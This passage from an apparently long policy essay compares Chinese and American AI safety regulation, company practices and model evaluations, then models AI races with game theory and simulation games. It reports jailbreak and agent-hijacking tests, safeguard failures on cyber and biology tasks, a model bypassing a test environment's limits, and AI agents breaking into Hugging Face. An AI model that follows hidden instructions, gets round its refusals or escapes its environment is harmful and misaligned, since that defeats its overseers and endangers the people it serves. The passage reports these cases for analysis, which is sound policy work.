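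But the framework also calls the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority". According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the framework doesn't tie any mandatory duty to how capable a model is. SemiAnalysis found that Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess the dangerous capabilities of frontier models or publish the results.

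Chinese officials' interest in loss of control has risen quickly. In July 2026 Xi mentioned it in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first known reference to the danger as one specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina, a Stanford project, cautions that the speech doesn't clearly show concern about alignment as foreign researchers understand it. Chinese AI policy has long made frequent use of the word "controllable", which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a safety report of late 2025 because it thought the danger was unlikely soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Readers in Washington could form opposite impressions of what China believes, depending on whether they quote Xi or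 the think tank.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. A company can release a new chatbot nationwide without filing anything with the federal government. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that no comprehensive federal rule requires companies to tell the public about serious AI incidents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean comparison of the two systems, describes American AI governance as scattered among agencies, with state laws and companies' own policies filling the gap.

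California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is the most important of these state laws. It took effect in January 2026 and is the successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The companies write their own frameworks, so a company can comply by meeting a lax standard that it set itself.

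New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, including a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois laws bar AI systems from acting as therapists and employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Like most of China's binding rules, these Illinois laws govern how people use AI.

State law in the United States covers some of what Chinese law leaves out. California requires a developer to write down how it would deal with a catastrophe, but lets it release the model without approval. In China, a developer needs a regulator's approval before release, but the regulator mostly checks for other things. It's hard to say which approach would do more to prevent a disaster, because a regulator that can stop a launch does little good if it doesn't test for the danger, and a company that has found the danger may launch anyway.

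### What developers do

American companies started publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the early ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they committed developers to test for dangerous capabilities, typically during training, before release, and after release, and set conditions for halting development if protections weren't good enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

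Companies can also change these promises. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had been the company most closely associated with such pledges, rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. The safeguard now depends partly on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, so it is likely to provide less protection when competition is close.

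The federal government's own effort came in September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it might still matter because a company that refused an audit it had publicly promised would have to explain why.

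In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, made a similar promise, signing AI safety commitments that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took this as evidence of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. The China Media Project replies that ten of the signatories also helped write the CAC's content standard, so they probably understood "safety" partly in the party's sense. Both readings could be true of the same company, since a developer can test a chatbot both for remarks about Taiwan and for advice on nerve gas.

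The companies have since published few safety results. SemiAnalysis searched for safety results tied to each of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found them for 31 models, or 3.6%, and the companies had published them by launch for only nine. The percentage probably exaggerates the problem because it counts minor updates the same as flagship models, and SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies. Its other finding is harder to dismiss: no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

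The companies may test in private. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese developers can register for safety evaluations by a government-linked research academy. They must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but neither China nor the United States requires developers to tell the public about them. Companies can also withdraw what they disclose. Colville gives the example of Z.ai, which built a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and announced that it would publish future findings through state databases.

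GLM-5.3 is also the best example of a Chinese company slowing down for safety. Z.ai held back the weights in the summer of 2026 because of the model's ability to hack, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a real sacrifice for a company whose appeal rests on open models. But Z.ai only delayed the release, and it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* was reporting that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI was curbing the use of its Kimi model for cyber offence.

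China also has a counterpart to the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) started in February 2025 as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and that it showed few signs of testing models itself. Several of its members do run tests, including some on whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests sometimes unclear.

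CnAISDA gives a platform to people who have worried about catastrophic risk for years, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. Chinese safety research has also had little funding. In January 2024 Sixth Tone reported that the state had yet to make a major investment in the field, and quoted a researcher, Fu Jie, who could spend less than 30% of his time on safety, partly for lack of money. But Tse wrote in 2025 that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year, which suggests that funding, or at least interest, has grown since.

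The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, tries to compare companies directly. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and says it wants the index to put pressure on companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents and a questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

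eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek, France's Mistral and America's xAI failed. The other two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, passed, which puts them ahead of xAI but behind the best American companies. The index marks companies down for not disclosing information, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI didn't answer its questionnaire, so it is a better measure of openness than of how dangerous a company's models are.

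### How the models perform in tests

Most of the detailed public testing of Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The department also writes the chip controls, and it describes CAISI's work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI therefore has some reason to want Chinese models to look bad, but it publishes its methods in detail, and its reports include results favorable to the Chinese side.

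CAISI published a study of DeepSeek in September 2025. It tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and found that DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other prohibited tasks in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on the American models.

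CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is now the more useful study because it covers a much newer model, which was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, then tried again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. No public hijacking attack worked on it, but when CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the American closed models were.

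GLM-5.2's safeguards failed in other areas. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, without saying that the purpose was malicious. The model never refused, even over as many as 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI didn't check whether these answers were correct, so the test measured only GLM-5.2's willingness to answer.

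CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests, and it completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had switched off the extra safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so these results don't show how often an American product would have refused.

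The GLM-5.2 comparison has the reverse problem. CAISI ran the downloaded Chinese weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service, while the American models kept the filters that their ordinary users meet. A Chinese company could fairly object that the comparison was unequal. But anyone who wants to misuse GLM-5.2 can download it as CAISI did and, as CAISI points out, can also alter the weights to remove the refusals. A determined user could therefore get at least as much from the model as CAISI did. Openness explains only part of the gap, since the American systems in the DeepSeek study included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight.

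Evidence from China supports the same conclusion, and it comes from groups that don't share CAISI's interests. Concordia AI scores models on a risk index that combines how capable a model is in a dangerous field with how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found low, stable risk scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models in every field it covered. Scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early, then fell in some fields. Concordia's founder publicly argues that China takes safety seriously, so the group is unlikely to have invented an American lead. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

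Concordia's later reports are less favorable to both countries. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. When it launched a new version of the platform in July, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may be due to the new version's method.

In a late 2025 article for the China Media Project, Colville described getting instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. He asked how a country "so fixated on AI regulation" could trail one with almost none on such a basic matter. This was a journalist's demonstration on a few models, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. Chinese companies probably focus on the tests their models have to pass.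 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, as one would expect if the company had concentrated on what Chinese regulators and users would see.

### How American safeguards look from China

Chinese officials and state media could make a similar mistake about the United States, and there are signs that some do. Much of the Chinese comment that has reached foreign readers concerns the motives behind American safeguards. China Daily dismissed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A Chinese reader could not learn from this, or from the Global Times attack on the same essay, whether Anthropic's tests work.

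More seriously, TC260 criticises closed models in its 2026 framework because the developer designs the safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders can't see and have trouble auditing. Most leading American models are closed, so this criticism applies mainly to them, and many American critics would agree with it. TC260 also acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms in open models, the kind China specialises in, and that the developer can't repair every copy.

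The same document lists American export controls as a safety risk, though it doesn't name the United States. It says that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. For a Chinese hospital or power company that depends on an AI system, losing chips or software updates could be as disruptive as a bug. An American official would still say that calling export controls a safety risk misuses the word "safety". Officials from the two countries could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent but disagree about whether American export controls endanger it.

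Some Chinese officials see American models as a threat. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. American companies limit who can use their models for hacking, but this gives Chen no reassurance if he thinks the American government would be among the users. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), citing Newsweek, reports that Chen also put the threat to regime security first among six risks from AI. He would therefore see a foreign model that criticises the Communist Party as a hazard even if it refused to answer questions about anthrax.

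### Three different mistakes

People can wrongly assume that a rival country has no AI safeguards. David Sacks came close to this when he defended the repeal of Biden's safety order. The mistake is easy to make because most of the evidence is in another language or inside a company. Sheehan argues that leaders with no information about the other side's testing will "understandably assume the worst". A Chinese official who knows only that there is no federal AI safety law in the United States could likewise conclude that American companies do whatever they like, overlooking California's law and the companies' own tests.

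Observers can also wrongly assume that a rival's rules cover catastrophic risk. An American who hears that China tests every chatbot before release may think the tests cover bioweapons, when they are mostly about politics. Colville accused a group of scientists of a similar mistake after they wrote in Nature that China was "leading the world in AI governance". A Chinese observer could likewise overestimate the White House accord, which has auditors, committees and the president's signature but no legal force. This mistake is dangerous for people who want cooperation, because they may rely on protections that don't exist.

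The remaining mistake, misjudging one's own safeguards, gets the least attention. In 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the kind of risk that worried Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they encountered it, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). By then the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed the limits of a British test environment. Americans, by contrast, are tempted to credit their whole country with the habits of two or three firms, which test for catastrophic risks more than anyone else. OpenAI was one of those firms, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face.

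Evidence from 2026 indicates that China's safeguards against catastrophic misuse are weaker than those of the leading American companies, which gives the argument for keeping an American lead a reasonable premise. But the difference is between particular companies, and it depends largely on promises that those companies can withdraw. Loosening safety rules to protect the American lead would reduce the safety advantage that is supposed to justify keeping it.

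## How beliefs, leads and hostility change the risk

A government's mistake about a rival's safeguards can be harmless if the government would have chosen the same policy anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to identify when such mistakes matter. Researchers have also used it to study when a lead makes AI safer and whether hostility can cancel the benefit. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much Washington or Beijing would value winning. The examples can help show whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, but they are little guide to its size.

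### When a wrong belief causes a race

Suppose two states each choose between restraint, which means keeping their safety tests and not rushing, and racing. Each state's payoff is a number for how good the result is from its own point of view:

| | Rival is restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State is restrained | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to be restrained. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare. The payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 3, not above 4, because even one racing state endangers both.

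Let p be the probability that the rival will be restrained. The expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for racing. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above 2/3.

A state that puts the probability at 1/2 will race, since it expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint. If the true probability is 0.8, racing is a mistake, because the expected payoff is 2.8 from racing and 3.2 from restraint. The loss could easily be larger, because the rival will probably race too once it sees the first state racing, and both will then get 2 when they could have had 4.

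The threshold is as high as 2/3 because one of the two possible mistakes loses more than the other. A state that trusts a racing rival gets 0 when it could have had 2, while a state that races against a restrained rival loses only 1. People who want to keep a lead are therefore right that trust can be the worse mistake, and in this game they can reasonably ask for better than even odds before showing restraint. But they should still change their minds if good evidence puts the chance that the rival will show restraint above 2/3.

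If the 3 is changed to a 5, racing against a restrained rival becomes the best result. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from restraint whatever p is. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Correcting a false belief about the rival would not change the decision to race. An official who learned that China had excellent safeguards and no wish to race would still race to get the 5.

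*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that people who say "if we don't build it, they will" are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing in the same form, then rejects it, partly because a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race. The calculation above treats p as fixed, but p depends partly on what the state itself does, because a rival can see new data centres and export controls.

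Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they argue that under the same assumptions a race would create a serious risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival should then prefer mutual restraint to winning.

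This is a good argument about what states ought to prefer, but it is weaker as a prediction because leaders may not believe in the dangers. Hegseth's and Trump's remarks about moving fast and winning suggest that the American government would put a 5 in the table.

### Which game RAND finds

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when each game applies. They find a prisoner's dilemma only if the expected gain from racing is greater than the danger it creates.

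In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance, x, of being first that is above zero but less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons or war. Before subtracting c, a country that accelerates against a slower rival can expect to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is what they call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game above.

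If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the expected gain is 2. With c = 1, both countries accelerate. With c = 3, a country prefers the baseline pace if it sees a high enough probability, p, that its rival will keep to that pace. Under RAND's payoffs, p times c must be greater than the expected gain, so p must again be above 2/3. If c were 6, a probability above 1/3 would be enough. A government that takes the dangers of AI more seriously therefore needs less trust in its rival.

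Officials can also misjudge the cost c. In a prisoner's dilemma, correcting their beliefs about the rival does no good, but correcting their beliefs about the danger could turn the game into an assurance game. An alarming accident might do the same. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he had not changed his mind about the Chinese government.

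Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and dangers alike, but the result can be bad even if only one of them sees a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Washington would put a 5 in the table and Beijing a 3. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows Washington will race, so it races too, because racing gets it 2 and holding back alone would get it 0. A government with little interest in AGI could well be drawn into a race this way. If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, as the RAND report suggests it may, the difference between A and B is smaller for China, and it has less reason to race unless it expects the Americans to.

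The model assumes that both countries face the full harm once either accelerates, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. This favours racing, because a country whose rival is accelerating can't improve safety by being careful itself. The assumption conflicts with the argument for a lead, which depends on a careful winner being safer than a careless one.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round, with some chance each time that AGI arrives and ends the game. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, since both countries can still expect a long period of ordinary benefits from cooperation. It also requires each country to notice when the other has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification, or checking that a state does what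 it agreed to do. A government that waits until AGI looks imminent to seek an agreement may find that this threat no longer works. A later RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), lets shared dangers accumulate over time, which could make states more willing to cooperate.

### A larger lead and a more hostile rival

RAND's countries either accelerate or don't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, allow for degrees of caution, which makes it possible to ask how much safety a lead buys. They were working at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute when they published the model. Its rules are simple:

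- Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

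Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead in capability d, and the enmity e. To win, the team behind has to cut its own safety level to just below s − d, so winning is worth almost s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The team behind is indifferent when

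s(1 − e) = s − d, which simplifies to s = d/e.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, its rival would cut corners and overtake it, and if it were less safe, it would take extra risk for no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give this result with little derivation, but it is correct. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get the same formula as a special case of a more general model.

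In this model, a larger lead improves safety only if it grows by a greater percentage than enmity does. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. A lead of 0.3 means that the leader could take 30% of full precautions and still tie with a rival that took none, so it can't be converted into months. If the leader's government restricts chip sales, and this raises the lead to 0.4 but enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. The policy would have improved safety if enmity had stayed below about 0.67.

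The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead increases safety, but only if hostility doesn't rise too much. If the same chip controls had left enmity at 0.5, the safety level would have risen from 0.6 to 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation uses only the enmity of the trailing team. If the United States leads, its caution is limited by how much China would mind an American victory, not by how much Americans would mind a Chinese one. Some arguments for a lead are therefore partly self-defeating. A Chinese leader who feared the political change that Amodei's entente strategy called for would have had more reason to cut corners.

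Enmity can also come from high stakes, even without a long quarrel. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet, because the loser is only slightly worse off. When American officials say that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world, they raise the stakes for China as well as for the United States.

Some people might prefer a disaster to losing. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility, which corresponds to an enmity above 1, but leave it out of their model, although it isn't absurd. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

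A large lead looks less helpful in other models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states choose whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, the state behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and terrified of losing may gamble, and the leader can't prevent that just by getting further ahead.

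### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their summary that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's, though one might expect the opposite. Their formulas only partly support that conclusion. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give for two teams in two invented situations.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
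|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. But if the teams already know their own capabilities, learning about each other lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point in the body of the paper.

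When a team knows only that it is weak, it cuts corners in the hope of winning anyway. If it can also see that its rival is far ahead, it may give up, which lets the leader be careful. If it sees that its rival is only slightly ahead, both teams cut corners.

Complete ignorance is probably no longer possible. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers have a much better idea of what they can get from more compute.

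Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, the odds depend on decisiveness, which measures how reliably a higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 73% chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety improves a state's odds by more. Knowing a rival's capability increases the danger only when decisiveness is high. In one of their simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, it starts to do so at a decisiveness of about 6.

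It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Gains from compute are fairly predictable, so a small advantage could be reliable, but DeepSeek's rapid reply to o1 suggests that a competitor with fewer resources has a real chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that officials who believe hype about rapid and certain progress can increase the risk unnecessarily. They had the large language models of 2023 in mind and thought that human-level AI was decades away, a forecast that has since become much less common.

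They also studied what happens when one state is less concerned about a disaster than the other. They expected autocracies to be less concerned, mainly because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. The less concerned state cuts corners, and the more concerned one does the same to keep up. A false belief would have the same effect. If the American government wrongly thought China was indifferent to disaster, it would lower its standards to match corner-cutting that wasn't happening. The evidence that Chinese models are less resistant to misuse doesn't settle how much the Chinese government would mind a catastrophe.

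The loser of a race may also cause a disaster, for example if a company that comes second still releases a dangerous model. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both competitors in their model affect the chance of disaster, each took fewer precautions, because each bore the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution while the benefit depended partly on the other.

### How one country's measures affect the other's

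In these models enmity is fixed before the race begins. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who studied the causes of war, tried to describe how rivalry changes over time. He wrote two equations for an arms race:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, or in this case of adversarial AI policy, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. k is how strongly the first country reacts to the second, a is how strongly the burden of its own measures holds it back, and g is its grievance, meaning any reason to build up that doesn't depend on what the rival is doing. l, b and h are the corresponding numbers for the second country.

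With k = l = 0.5 and the other numbers equal to 1, the levels stop changing when x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1, so both countries settle at 2. If both grievances double, both countries settle at 4. If only the first country's grievance doubles, the first country settles at about 3.3 and the second at about 2.7. The second country's measures are then a third higher than before, though its own grievance has not changed.

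The rivalry has a stable level only if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the costs holding the countries back outweigh their reactions to each other. With k = l = 1.2, ab is 1 and kl is 1.44, so both levels rise without limit. Stronger reactions can also raise the stable level a lot before that point. At k = l = 0.9, the countries settle at 10 instead of 2.

Nobody seems to have good estimates of k and l for AI policy, so we can't use the equations to work out whether the United States and China are close to the limit. The equations also treat governments as reacting automatically. Richardson knew this, and said they showed what people would do if they didn't stop to think. A high level of arms also doesn't always lead to war. Emery-Xu and colleagues report in their review of the research that early studies, including Richardson's, linked rapid build-ups to war, but later ones found the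 link only for some kinds of arms race.

Whether toughness works depends mainly on the sign of l. Richardson assumed that a country answers its rival's build-up with one of its own, and Herz's security dilemma gives a reason why even a peaceful country would. But some countries might back down when they face a stronger opponent, which would make l negative. If l is −0.5 and the other numbers are the same as at the start, the first country settles at 1.2 and the second at 0.4. If the first country's grievance then doubles, its own level rises to 2 and its rival's falls to 0.

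Jervis described these two possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, rivalry grows because each side mistakes the other's fear for aggression. The remedy is reassurance, since threats make a frightened state more dangerous. In his deterrence model, rivalry grows because one side is aggressive and takes restraint for weakness. The remedy is firmness, since concessions encourage the aggressor to ask for more. Either policy does harm if a government uses it on the wrong kind of rival, and the rival's behaviour often fits both models. For example, a Chinese programme to build AI chips could be meant to prepare for domination or to protect against the next American ban.

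American policy has at times followed each model. The 2022 chip controls make sense to someone who sees China as an ambitious power that needs stopping. Someone who accepts the spiral model would have expected the controls to convince Beijing that Washington wanted to hold China back, and would have advised the Americans to say clearly what they did not intend to restrict.

The decision to allow sales of H200 chips relaxed export controls, though its supporters weren't trying to reassure anyone. China responded by restricting imports of the chips, which fits neither of Jervis's models very well. In Richardson's terms, the response looks more like a large h, a reason to build up that no longer depends much on what the United States does from month to month. The earlier controls may have helped create that reason, so China's response doesn't show that American policy has no effect.

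### What the models leave out

Companies are the most serious omission. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do, but most of the strongest AI systems come from private firms that compete with each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the lead that matters is the gap between the top two teams, which may both be American. If one American company is a week ahead of another, a year's lead over China gives it little room for caution, unless it minds losing to its American rival much less than losing to China. Adding teams also usually raises the risk. With an enmity of 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

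A government that wants to use its lead for safety work therefore has to stop its own companies from racing each other. Amodei's proposal for common limits among companies in democratic countries would do this. Removing safety rules to beat China does the opposite, since it leaves each American company free to use the national lead to get ahead of the others.

The two-country models also leave out every other state. The United States and China might trust each other and still worry that a third country would use a pause to catch up. An American lead could reassure a US ally but alarm a neutral country that expects to depend on the winner.

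The models also assume that a developer knows how safe its own system is. Suppose a company has a lead of 0.4, its rival has an enmity of 0.5, and the company chooses a safety level of 0.8. It thinks it is taking a 20% risk of disaster, but if its precautions work only half as well as it believes, the true risk is 60%. The company could make this mistake even with the best possible information about China. A longer lead would help only if the company used the time to discover what was wrong.

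Another objection is that all these models treat safety as something that slows a developer down. *Against racing to AGI* reports the argument, popular among supporters of a race, that alignment research needs more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. If that is right, a slower developer may also learn more slowly how to make AI safe. But a developer that races still needs to stop long enough to use what it has learned, so the argument doesn't remove the conflict between speed and safety.

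### What simulation games add

People in a simulation can bluff, panic and misunderstand each other in ways that are hard to model mathematically. In Intelligence Rising, the best-documented game of this kind, players act as governments and AI companies trying to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the lessons that the game's three lead facilitators drew from 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024.

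Players who ran companies often stressed safety when talking to governments and neglected it internally. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down occurred, usually after governments had taken some control of the companies, but deception was common and trust was hard to keep. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

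Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. This is weak evidence against the assumption that losing is fatal, although the designers' rules for how quickly AI advances must have influenced the result.

Over the years, the facilitators became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see guarantees of autonomy, for both democracies and non-democracies, as critical to a good outcome. In the models' terms, such a guarantee lowers enmity by making it less terrible to lose. It could therefore improve safety without changing anyone's lead, if the loser believed that the winner would keep its word.

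These games are weaker evidence than they may seem, because their designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI and the facilitators drew the lessons from memory instead of counting what happened in each game. The moderator also decides some of the consequences. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which reflects the moderator's view of how China would respond.

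The information most needed for the models is how a Chinese leader would react, and the players may not know this either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. It must be harder still for an outsider to play a Chinese leader convincingly.

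## What earlier arms races show

Players in a simulation have to guess how a rival leader would react. For some past rivalries, archives and memoirs now show what leaders on both sides believed and did. Six cases from the Second World War and the Cold War are relevant to AI policy, including fears that turned out to be groundless, a trade sanction that led to war, and a treaty that one side broke on a huge scale while the other kept it.

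### The fear of a German atomic bomb

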